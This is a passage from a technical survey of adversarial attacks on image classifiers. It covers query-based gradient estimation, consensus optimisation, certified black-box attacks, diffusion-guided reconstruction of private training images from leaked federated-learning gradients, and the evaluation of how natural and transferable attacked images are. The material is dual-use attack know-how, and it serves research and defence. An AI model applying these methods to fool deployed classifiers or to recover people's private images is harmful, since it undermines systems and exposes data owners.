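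If the loss values are noisy, however, a smaller radius ζ also amplifies the noise. Independent noise of standard deviation s in each value becomes noise of √2·s/ζ in the slope estimate. With ℓ = 1 and s = 0.01, a radius of 0.01 gives a bias of at most 0.005 but noise of 1.4, whereas a radius of 1 gives noise of 0.014 but a bias of up to 0.5. The sum of the bias bound and the noise is smallest at a radius of about 0.17, where each is about 0.08. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) reports both failures in experiments, with too much noise at small radii and too much bias at large ones. A victim model that uses randomized input purification produces this kind of noise. If the randomness is in the attacker's own denoiser, the attacker can use the same random draw at both points, which cancels much of the noise.

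For a full gradient in m dimensions, *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) bounds the estimator's bias by ½ℓmζ, which is very loose when m is large. The estimator's average is the mean of the true gradients within distance ζ of x, and each of those differs from ∇φ(x) by at most ℓζ, so the bias is also at most ℓζ. For a latent of 3136 numbers with ℓ = 1 and ζ = 0.001, the published bound is about 1.6 and the simpler bound is 0.001.

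The same paper proves that projected steps with such estimates approach a stationary point at a rate of order 1/√N over N iterations. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the set of allowed points is convex and bounded, as it is under a pixel budget. Reaching a stationary point does not guarantee that the victim model makes a mistake.

### Search guided by a prior

Estimating a gradient in thousands of dimensions from random directions is inefficient. An attacker often has a hint, such as a surrogate model's gradient or the previous step's estimate. Cheng and colleagues analyse a method that measures the slope along the hint and along q random directions perpendicular to it and to one another. The estimate g is the projection of the true gradient onto the space these directions span, and the method moves from x to x − g/ℓ.

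The estimate's quality is its squared cosine with the true gradient. If the hint has squared cosine D, the expected value for the estimate is

D + (1 − D) · q/(m − 1).

Suppose this is at least a at every step. Then after T steps

E[φ(x_T)] − φ* ≤ 2ℓR²/(a(T + 1)),

where φ* is the lowest possible loss and R is the largest distance from the minimiser to any point whose loss is no higher than at the start. This theorem bounds the loss itself. It assumes that φ is convex and smooth, that R is finite, that the search has no constraints and that the measured slopes are exact.

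With m = 3136 and 31 queries, even a poor hint, whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.2, makes the bound about five times smaller. Using the hint with 30 random directions gives a = 0.049, while using 31 random directions gives a = 0.0099. A useless hint wastes one query per step and does almost no other harm.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that using the previous estimate as the hint makes the method less sensitive to its step size. They tested this with targeted attacks on 500 handwritten digits. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596 without a hint, but only from 484 to 572 with the previous estimate as the hint.

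They leave non-convex losses to future work, and *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) argues that their proof does not extend to them directly. Part of it does, however. Their lemma on a single step uses only smoothness, and summing it over T steps gives

min E‖∇φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2ℓ(φ(x₀) − φ*)/(aT),

provided a is a fixed lower bound. The convex theorem's bound on the loss becomes a bound on stationarity.

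The pixel budget is a harder obstacle because clipping can turn a step that would raise the loss into one that lowers it. Suppose the loss the attacker wants to raise has gradient (−1, 2), and the only direction tested is (1, 1). The gradient estimate is then (0.5, 0.5). If the second coordinate is already at its upper limit, clipping reduces the move to (0.5, 0), which lowers the loss. An estimator whose average is the smoothed gradient avoids this systematic error, though it can still be wrong on a particular step. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* uses such an estimator and relies on hints only to reduce its variance.

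### When the loss contains a denoiser

None of these theorems covers a loss such as L(f(D(x, σ)), y), but their assumptions show what the loss would have to satisfy for them to apply. Convexity already fails in the earlier example with data at −1 and 1. The denoiser there is an S-shaped curve, so even a linear loss of the denoised value is not convex.

Smoothness can still hold, but the denoiser's sharp curvature limits the trial radius. To keep the slope error within 10 per cent of the steepest slope in this example, the radius can be at most 0.065 at σ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at σ = 0.1. Away from the midpoint, the slope becomes very small. At x = 0.1 and σ = 0.1 it is below 0.000001, so even tiny amounts of noise in the loss hide it.

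Diffuse-and-denoise has an advantage here because it adds noise before denoising, which smooths the average loss. Let h be the loss as a function of the noisy image, and suppose its slope never exceeds C. The gradient of the average loss E[h(x + σz)] then changes by at most about 0.8C/σ per unit of distance, even if the classifier has kinks. This bound holds because the second derivatives of the average loss are averages of ∇h times a standard Gaussian number, divided by σ, and the mean absolute value of such a number is about 0.8. In the example, smoothing lowers the largest second derivative from 12 to at most 6.4 at σ = 0.5, and from 7,700 to at most 800 at σ = 0.1. The stationarity theorems can therefore apply to the average loss, although an attacker who uses a few draws gets only a noisy estimate of it.

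A search over inverted DDIM latents adds no such noise, so the loss keeps any kinks in the victim model. *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing* (2025) covers losses that have bounded slope but need not be smooth. With a shrinking trial radius, its method converges to Clarke stationary points, where some weighted average of the surrounding gradients is zero. With a constant radius, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of those points, and the result needs an extra assumption. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an attacker can't use it to estimate how many queries the search will take.

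### Consensus-based optimisation

Some random searches move a population of candidates. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) applies one of them to attacks in which the attacker sees the victim's output scores but not its gradients. Each iteration computes a consensus point, the average of all candidates weighted by exp(−αφ), where φ is a candidate's loss, so candidates with a lower loss count for more. If the only candidates are 0 and 1, with losses 0 and 2, the consensus point is 0.12 for α = 1 and 0.00005 for α = 5. Every candidate then moves towards the consensus point and takes a random step, which is larger for candidates farther from it.

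A simpler variant, consensus hopping, redraws all candidates around the consensus point with a fixed spread. Roith and colleagues prove that with infinitely many samples, both consensus hopping and NES, the gradient estimator from the latent query attacks, take a gradient step plus a small error. For step sizes η₁, η₂, … and a smooth loss, they obtain

min ‖∇φ(x_k)‖² ≤ 4(φ(x₁) − φ* + CΣη_k²)/Ση_k,

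where the minimum and the sums run over the steps taken and C depends on ℓ. This bounds stationarity. With a constant step size η, the bound after N steps is of order 1/(Nη) + η, so it never reaches zero. The paper limits each step to the larger of 1/(4ℓ) and 1, but the proof needs the smaller.

Roith and colleagues leave the finite-sample case open because a proof would need good bounds on the estimator's variance. *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing* (2026) gives such bounds for an estimator that also normalises its weights. The mean squared error grows with the dimension and shrinks with the number of samples. The experiments of Roith and colleagues mostly used 50 candidates, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 pixel values, so their theorem's assumption of infinitely many samples is far from practical conditions.

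The full consensus method has its own convergence theory for non-convex losses, much of it for the limit of infinitely many candidates. Its results on attacks were mixed:

- On CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel budget of 0.05, every targeted attack succeeded. The consensus method needed 494 queries on average, compared with 1,823 for NES and 1,833 for consensus hopping.
- On ImageNet, untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 failed on 1.5 per cent of images, about the same as NES, but needed 417 queries on average instead of 1,388.
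- Targeted attacks on the same model failed on 3.5 per cent of images, compared with 1.7 per cent for NES, and needed more queries. On two other classifiers, however, the consensus method's median query count was lower than that of NES.

Consensus-based optimisation with Gaussian noise succeeded on only 19.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs against Inception-v3 when the attack could change only their low-frequency components. Roith and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with steps along one component at a time, which raised success to 59.1 per cent, still below the 68.7 per cent of NES. They acknowledge that the standard analysis of consensus-based optimisation does not cover this noise. A similar change, adding random squares to the image, cut the failure rate of another attack from 20.9 to 1.2 per cent. The theory therefore does not cover the algorithms that did better on these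 harder tasks. None of the experiments used a diffusion model.

### A lower bound on the chance of success

An attacker can get a guarantee about wrong labels by measuring them directly. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a whole distribution of adversarial images instead of a single one. The distribution consists of a mean image x′ plus random noise w, and the attack aims for

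P[f(x′ + w) ≠ y] ≥ p,

where f returns only a label and p is a threshold such as 90 per cent.

To test a candidate mean, the attacker draws many noisy copies, submits them all and counts the wrong labels. A standard confidence interval for proportions converts the count into a lower bound on the success probability. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 940 wrong labels out of 1,000 give a bound of about 91 per cent, and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 99.3 per cent. With only 50 copies, the attacker cannot certify a success probability of 90 per cent at this confidence level, because the bound is 87 per cent even if all 50 labels are wrong.

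The attacker next moves the mean towards the clean image to make the change smaller. A theorem says how far it can go without new queries. For Gaussian noise of level σ, a shift δ keeps the success probability at p or above if

‖δ‖ ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹(p̂) − Φ⁻¹(p)],

where p̂ is the measured bound and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof considers the least favourable victim, whose decision boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift. Moving the mean by ‖δ‖ then costs ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p̂ = 0.993 and p = 0.9, the shift can be up to 0.30. The attacker can test the new mean and shift again until the bound comes down to p.

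This result bounds the success probability without assuming smoothness or convexity, but repeated testing weakens the guarantee. The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to one test, and the search may test up to 85 starting means and make 72 shifts. In the worst case, the chance that at least one of those tests passes by luck is about 16 per cent, unless the attacker retests the final mean with fresh queries.

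Adding noise makes the images visibly grainy, so Hong and colleagues also tried denoising them. They choose the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and run the reverse process from there. The guarantee still holds because the argument works for any classifier, including the denoiser followed by the victim. But the attacker has to count wrong labels after denoising, because a bound measured on the noisy images would not carry over to the denoised ones.

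The table gives their results for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25. Distances are Euclidean and measured from the clean image, and each test used 500 or 1,000 queries.

| Data | Denoising | Distance of the sampled images | Distance of the mean | Tests per image | Images certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 12.95 | 2.34 | 14.35 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9.04 | 10.38 | 30.89 | 91.30 |
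| ImageNet | No | 24.32 | 0.72 | 5.60 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 8.48 | 7.30 | 12.85 | 100.0 |

Denoising brought the images closer to the originals and left the share of certified images almost unchanged, but it doubled the number of tests and pushed the mean much farther from the clean image. This is probably because the noise itself had caused many of the errors. On ImageNet without denoising, the mean was only 0.72 from the original, so the victim model may have misclassified the images simply because they were so noisy. Once a denoiser removes the noise, the shift in the mean has to cause the errors.

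The perturbations in the certified images are also large. A perturbation that changes every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget of 8/255 has length 1.74, about a fifth of the 9.04 in the table. The certificate covers only the victim's label, so it does not show that a person would still see the original object.

### Progress per step when rebuilding private images

The closest published bound on how fast an attack loss changes under diffusion guidance is for a different kind of attack, which reconstructs training images from the gradients shared in federated learning. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending gradients computed on their data instead of the data itself. A gradient can still reveal the image it was computed from, so participants may add random noise to it. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed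 Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use a pretrained diffusion model to reconstruct images from these noisy gradients.

Here φ(x) is the distance between the leaked gradient and the one that the current clean estimate would produce. Each reverse step first makes the usual denoising move, of length k, and then moves a fixed distance √n·sₜ straight down the gradient of φ, where sₜ is the standard deviation of the sampler's fresh noise. With h = k + √n·sₜ, the theorem simplifies to

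φ(xₜ₋₁) − φ(xₜ) ≥ ½μh² − Gh,

where G is a bound on the size of ∇φ and μ measures strong convexity.

The left side of the inequality is negative when the loss falls, so the lower bound means that one step can reduce the loss by at most Gh − ½μh². The theorem does not guarantee any decrease, and if h exceeds 2G/μ, it implies that the loss must rise.

A simple example contradicts a second theorem in the paper, which states that the loss falls at every step. Let φ(x) = ½x², start at x = 0.1, and suppose the denoising move is zero and the guided move has length 1. The next point is −0.9, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.405, exactly the increase of 0.4 that the first theorem requires. The second theorem's proof fails because it compares the chosen point with another that is not guaranteed to be at the permitted distance.

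The proof assumes strong convexity, which is implausible for a loss computed through a neural network and a denoiser. It also assumes that the denoising move points exactly down the attack gradient, which is unnecessary if h is the actual length of the whole step.

The theorem's account of the protective noise also fails. Meng, Huang and colleagues set G proportional to exp(−1/(2v))/√v, where v is the variance of that noise, and conclude that more noise slows the attack. But this expression falls as v grows only when v is above 1, and their experiments used variances from 0.0001 to 0.1, where it rises. The expression comes from a lemma about Gaussian densities, whereas the slope of a Euclidean distance is 1 regardless of the noise.

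The paper's bounds on "reconstruction error" apply only to the error from replacing all plausible clean images with their average, not to the distance between the reconstructed image and the private one. The guided attacks on classifiers make the same replacement.

The experiments do show that adding noise to gradients helps protect training data. On face photographs, the mean squared error of the reconstructions rose from 0.0016 at the lowest noise variance to 0.125 at the highest. At a variance of 0.01, the error was 0.037, slightly lower than the 0.039 of the best earlier method. These figures are for the best intermediate image in each run, which an attacker could not identify without the original. The runs also combined the guided move with random sampling, so they did not follow the algorithm in the theorems. With noisy gradients, image quality peaked partway through a run and then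 declined because the attack began to fit the noise in the leaked gradient.

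## Whether the results stay close to natural images and transfer better

Diffusion-guided attacks rest on the empirical claims that their images lie near the data manifold and that this closeness helps them fool models the attacker never used. The convergence theorems, which concern the attack loss, and the certificates, which concern the victim model's label, do not establish either claim. Nobody can measure how far an image lies from the manifold of real photographs, so researchers use proxy measures.

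### What the automatic measures capture

FID compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the score is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices and tr adds up the diagonal. Suppose natural images have one feature, which equals −1 or 1 equally often. An attack produces the values −√2, 0 and √2 in the proportions 1:2:1. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the score is a perfect zero, yet half the attack's images sit midway between the natural clusters. Denoisers tend to fail in just such places.

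The score also depends on the reference set, so only an attack's increase over the clean photographs' score is informative, as in the November 2026 comparison by Chen, Cheng and colleagues.

LPIPS compares an altered image with its original, so it measures fidelity to the original rather than naturalness. If the original shows a cat, a natural photograph of a different cat would score badly, while the original with a trace of static added would score well.

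Denoiser reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its denoised version, seems a better measure for testing the manifold claim. For an ideal denoiser at very low noise, it is roughly the distance to the manifold. At higher noise it is also larger for unusual images. In the earlier example with data on the horizontal axis and σ = 0.5, the point (2, 0) on the axis has an error of 0.4, which is larger than the error of 0.3 for the off-axis point (0, 0.3). At σ = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 and 0.3, so the off-axis point correctly has the larger error.

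With a trained model, a low error may only mean that the image resembles the model's own output. *FIRE* (2024) reviews detectors that use reconstruction error to tell diffusion-generated images from real photographs, and *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) treats the two as samples from distinct distributions. A diffusion-generated image can therefore have a lower error than a real photograph.

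High reconstruction errors are also hard to interpret. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) shows that tiny, invisible perturbations can drastically change a diffusion model's reconstruction, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) deliberately raises the error to defeat such detectors. These perturbations may point off the manifold, but a viewer would not notice them.

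### What people notice

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest human test of these attacks, with 346 participants. Each person rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). An attack passed if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2.

All six attacks failed. Three use diffusion models: the latent-space DiffAttack, ACA, and the sampling method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. The other three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts hue and saturation, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of the image. In the table, the Fréchet distance applies FID's formula to DINOv2 features. The last column counts images that fooled all four models, a ResNet-50 and three transformers.

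| Attack | Success on the victim (%) | Rating gap, real minus altered | Fréchet distance | Fooled all four other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhang and Wischik | 8.1 | 1.11 | 1865 | 2.5 |
| ACA | 42.8 | 1.87 | 793 | 52.9 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2 | 1.98 | 1329 | 1.4 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 2.39 | 696 | 17.2 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | 2.59 | 548 | 5.2 |
| NCF | 92.2 | 2.72 | 147 | 3.9 |

The smallest gap is more than five times the permitted margin. But the test was hard. The victim was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, so the attacks probably had to change images more than they would against an ordinary classifier. Participants also knew that some images were modified and looked for signs of it. Oddly smooth textures and damaged lettering revealed DiffAttack's changes, and deformed backgrounds revealed those made by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's method. ACA's images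 were essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks almost in reverse, giving the most conspicuous one, NCF, by far the best score. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a warning against automatic measures. Sample size may partly explain the reversal, because Fréchet distances come out too high when estimated from few images. Fazlija and colleagues scored only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for NCF and 241 for Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, and attacks with fewer images mostly have higher distances.

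Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid that problem but did little better. The most consistent of the 15 tested was TOPIQ, whose rank correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3.

### Do the more natural images transfer better?

If closeness to natural images causes transfer, the altered images that people find most convincing should fool more models. Fazlija and colleagues tested this within each attack by correlating each image's average rating with how many of four other models it fooled. The rank correlation was −0.16 for DiffAttack, −0.07 for ACA and −0.06 for the attack by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. All three correlations are small, though the first two are reliably below zero.

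These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Fifty people each rated 50 altered images, so the 1,125 DiffAttack images got about two ratings each. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. A larger change to an image is also probably both easier to see and more likely to fool another model, which could hide a real benefit of naturalness. A cleaner test would compare images that differ in realism but not in the size of the change. The comparison in which Diff-PGD outperformed PGD on other residual networks comes closer, because both methods' images stay within the same pixel budget, but it did not measure distance from the manifold.

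### Adversarial examples under diffusion inversion

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, looked for traces of an attack in the way a diffusion model reconstructs an image. They inverted each image with DDIM, reconstructed it, and trained an ordinary classifier to tell reconstructions of attacked images from reconstructions of clean ones. For each attack they collected 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successful adversarial ones, with no overlap, and kept a tenth for testing.

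On CIFAR-10, the detector was right for 95.4 per cent of images when the attack was PGD and 97.4 per cent when it was AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. On ImageNet, its accuracy against PGD was 93.2 per cent at a budget of only 1/255 and 99.8 per cent at 8/255. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, was the hardest to detect, with an accuracy of 88.9 per cent. The reconstruction needed many reverse steps. With 250 steps instead of 1000, accuracy against PGD at 1/255 fell to 53 per cent, little better than guessing.

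Lorenz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie off the manifold the diffusion model has learned. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that a classifier can tell attacked images from clean ones. A classifier can also tell cats from dogs, though both lie on the manifold. Detection also doesn't require a diffusion model. On ImageNet under AutoAttack, a detector based on frequency spectra reached 97.1 per cent, compared with 95.8 for the inversion detector. The inversion detector also did badly on attacks missing from its training data, which would be odd if it measured distance from the manifold and all attacks shared that property.

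Lorenz and colleagues included one diffusion-made attack, DiffAttack, and detected it with 99.9 per cent accuracy. But its images came from a separate data set, and DiffAttack shrinks its input from 256 to 224 pixels a side. Lorenz and colleagues restored the size by padding the left and bottom with zeros. The central crop used for testing would leave 16 pixels of padding on each of those sides. If the clean images had no such border, the border alone could have been enough to detect the attack. Stable Diffusion also leaves its own marks on DiffAttack's images, so the right comparison would have been clean photographs passed through Stable Diffusion without an attack.

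The test did not cover Diff-PGD or ACA. Since then, the main evidence on whether diffusion-made examples look natural has come from *SCOOTER*, whose raters could usually spot them. *DiffBreak*'s theorem holds even for a perfect purifier, but it does not settle whether these examples look natural.

### Manifold Anchored Bilevel Transfer

A transfer attack from September 2026 builds the manifold claim into its design. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* calls it Manifold Anchored Bilevel Transfer (MABT). Its anchoring operator P takes an altered image z and ideally returns the image u that minimises

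Ψ(u, z) + R(u), subject to ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Ψ penalises distance from z and R penalises distance from the data manifold. MABT never solves this problem. It substitutes a ready-made operation, by default shrinking the image to 90 per cent of its size and enlarging it again. The alternatives include storing pixel values with fewer bits, filtering out high frequencies, a trained denoiser called DnCNN and three diffusion models.

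The attack has two levels of optimisation:

- The lower level starts from an initial perturbation ξ and looks for the δ within the budget that maximises L(f(P(x + δ)), y), where f is the surrogate. This is Diff-PGD's loss with P in place of diffuse-and-denoise.
- The upper level chooses ξ so that the resulting δ has a high average loss on three slightly different copies of the surrogate. The attacker makes these by fine-tuning the surrogate and adding Gaussian noise to its weights.

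Differentiating the lower-level search with respect to ξ would take a lot of computation, so MABT treats that derivative as the identity. It updates ξ three times and then runs ten ordinary sign steps from there. Each of the three updates approximates the lower-level search with one sign step of size 1.0. The perturbation budget is 0.03, so clipping puts every pixel with a non-zero gradient at its limit. A smooth version of the method without the sign operation provably converges to a stationary point, but three updates are too few for the proven rate to be very informative.

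The tests combined seven basic attacks with three add-on methods in 28 configurations. In the 16 configurations of the main comparison, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and twelve victim models, MABT raised average success from 22.5 to 39.3 per cent. Every configuration improved, by 8 to 26 percentage points. Transformers remained hard to fool. Adding MABT to plain PGD raised success from 22.2 to 43.4 per cent on six standard convolutional networks, but only from 8.0 to 12.1 per cent on three transformers.

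An ablation on plain PGD shows that little of this depends on a learned model of images. The table gives average attack success on the twelve victim models, with the upper level enabled throughout.

| Operator inside the loss | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 |
| DnCNN, a trained denoiser | 21.3 |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4 |
| High-frequency filter | 25.9 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.6 |
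| Resizing | 28.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7 |
| Tiny-SD, a small diffusion model | 33.1 |

Resizing uses no learned information about photographs, yet it gives about two-thirds of the improvement of the best diffusion model. DnCNN is barely a point better than using no operator. The two best diffusion models beat resizing by 4 to 5 points but need much more computation, and the third does worse than resizing. MABT only approximates the diffusion models' gradients, so these results may understate how much they can help. Still, the simplest reading is that most of the gain comes from discouraging fine-grained noise that only the surrogate responds to. SIA's random transformations, which beat denoising in tests by Belousov and colleagues, support this reading.

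MABT also returns x + δ without applying the operator to it. The anchoring changes the loss but does not move the final image towards the manifold, and the paper reports no measure of how close that image is to it.

### The case against staying on the manifold

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that confining the search to a generator's outputs inherently limits it. The images that a generator with k latent variables can produce form a set of at most k dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixel values. That set may contain no adversarial image close to the original. It may not even contain the original, because encoding and decoding a photograph loses detail.

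Their attack encodes the photograph x as a latent w₀, searches for another latent w, and adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the photograph:

x + G(w) − G(w₀).

They call this difference a chord because it joins two points of the generator's output set. Suppose the generator can produce only points on the horizontal axis, the photograph is (2, 0.3), and the victim model errs whenever the first coordinate reaches 2.1. The nearest adversarial output is (2.1, 0), which is 0.32 from the photograph. Adding the chord (0.1, 0) to the photograph gives (2.1, 0.3), which is 0.1 away.

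Khine and colleagues say that chords enlarge the search space to as many as 2k dimensions. Their theorem proves only an upper bound of 2k, and it covers chords between all pairs of points. The attack fixes one end of each chord at w₀, so the images it can reach form a shifted copy of the generator's output set, which still has at most k dimensions. The shifted copy has the advantage of passing exactly through the photograph.

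In these tests, the victim model returns only a label. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the perturbation (smaller is better) over 200 ImageNet images or image pairs, alongside the best result from four pixel-space attacks.

| Victim and goal | Chords, 1,000 queries | Best pixel attack, 1,000 | Chords, 10,000 queries | Best pixel attack, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 7.3 | 23.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
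| VGG16, any wrong label | 12.0 | 12.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT, any wrong label | 11.0 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, chosen label | 65.9 | 61.9 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| ViT, chosen label | 44.2 | 48.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

Khine and colleagues report a sixfold reduction for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 relative to CGBA, the pixel attack whose search rule they borrow. But CGBA did badly in this test, and the reduction is only about 1.7-fold against the best pixel attack. For untargeted attacks on VGG16 and ViT, chords do better at 1,000 queries but worse at 10,000. A restricted search could well find a usable direction quickly but miss the best one, so this pattern may mean that using chords has not removed the restriction.

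A gender-recognition test on faces gives the closest comparison between the chord attack and a search that stays on the generator's manifold. Latent-HSJA, which searches the latents of a generative network, lowered its LPIPS only from 0.052 at 1,000 queries to 0.037 at 10,000. The chord attack started worse, at 0.111, but reached 0.010. This fits the argument that reconstruction error limits how close a search on the manifold can get to the original image, but the two attacks also differ in their generators and search rules. The ablation that removes the chord offers only example pictures, which turn blurry.

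Khine and colleagues used an autoencoder and left latent diffusion models to future work. The objection should partly apply to diffusion models too, because they also reconstruct photographs imperfectly, as APA's fitted model did even without an attack. The chord keeps the photograph's own detail but does not guarantee an image that the generator would produce.

### When the picture has changed class

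An image moved far enough along the manifold may really belong to another class. Fazlija and colleagues account for this in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, which requires that people still give the altered image its original label, that the victim model give it a different one, and that the image look about as unmodified as real images do. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* likewise requires a check that the original concept is preserved.

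Without that check, an attack that changes the object's true class can appear to succeed on both claims. If it turns a cat into a flawless dog, FID and reconstruction error don't reveal the problem, and the attack appears to transfer perfectly to every accurate classifier. LPIPS would probably be high, but a harmless change of pose could also raise it. Using another classifier to check that the cat is still there isn't reliable, because a transferable attack may fool that classifier too.

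The risk is greatest for the attacks that transfer best. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that optimising for transfer tends to add features of the target class to the image. NatADiff, one of the attacks they compare, even uses a prompt that names both the true class and the target class. In *SCOOTER*, ACA fooled all four extra models on more than half of the images, and its images resembled their originals the least. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, but the study cannot show how many because participants rated how modified each image looked and did not name the object in it.

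A small pixel budget makes an attack unlikely to change an image's true class, which is one reason to trust transfer results for Diff-PGD's perturbed images more than those for attacks without a budget. Even then, the original label can be ambiguous. An ImageNet photograph may show both a mountain and a skier but carry only one label, and an attack that shifts the classifier from one to the other has not caused a mistake. Fazlija and colleagues removed such photographs and those showing no ImageNet object, leaving 39,394 of the 50,000 validation images.

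Correcting a success rate requires asking people whether each altered image still shows the original object, as Dai and colleagues did for AdvDiff's handwritten digits. If the victim model assigns a different label to 900 of 1,000 images, but raters find that 150 of those 900 now show something else, the attack succeeded on 750.
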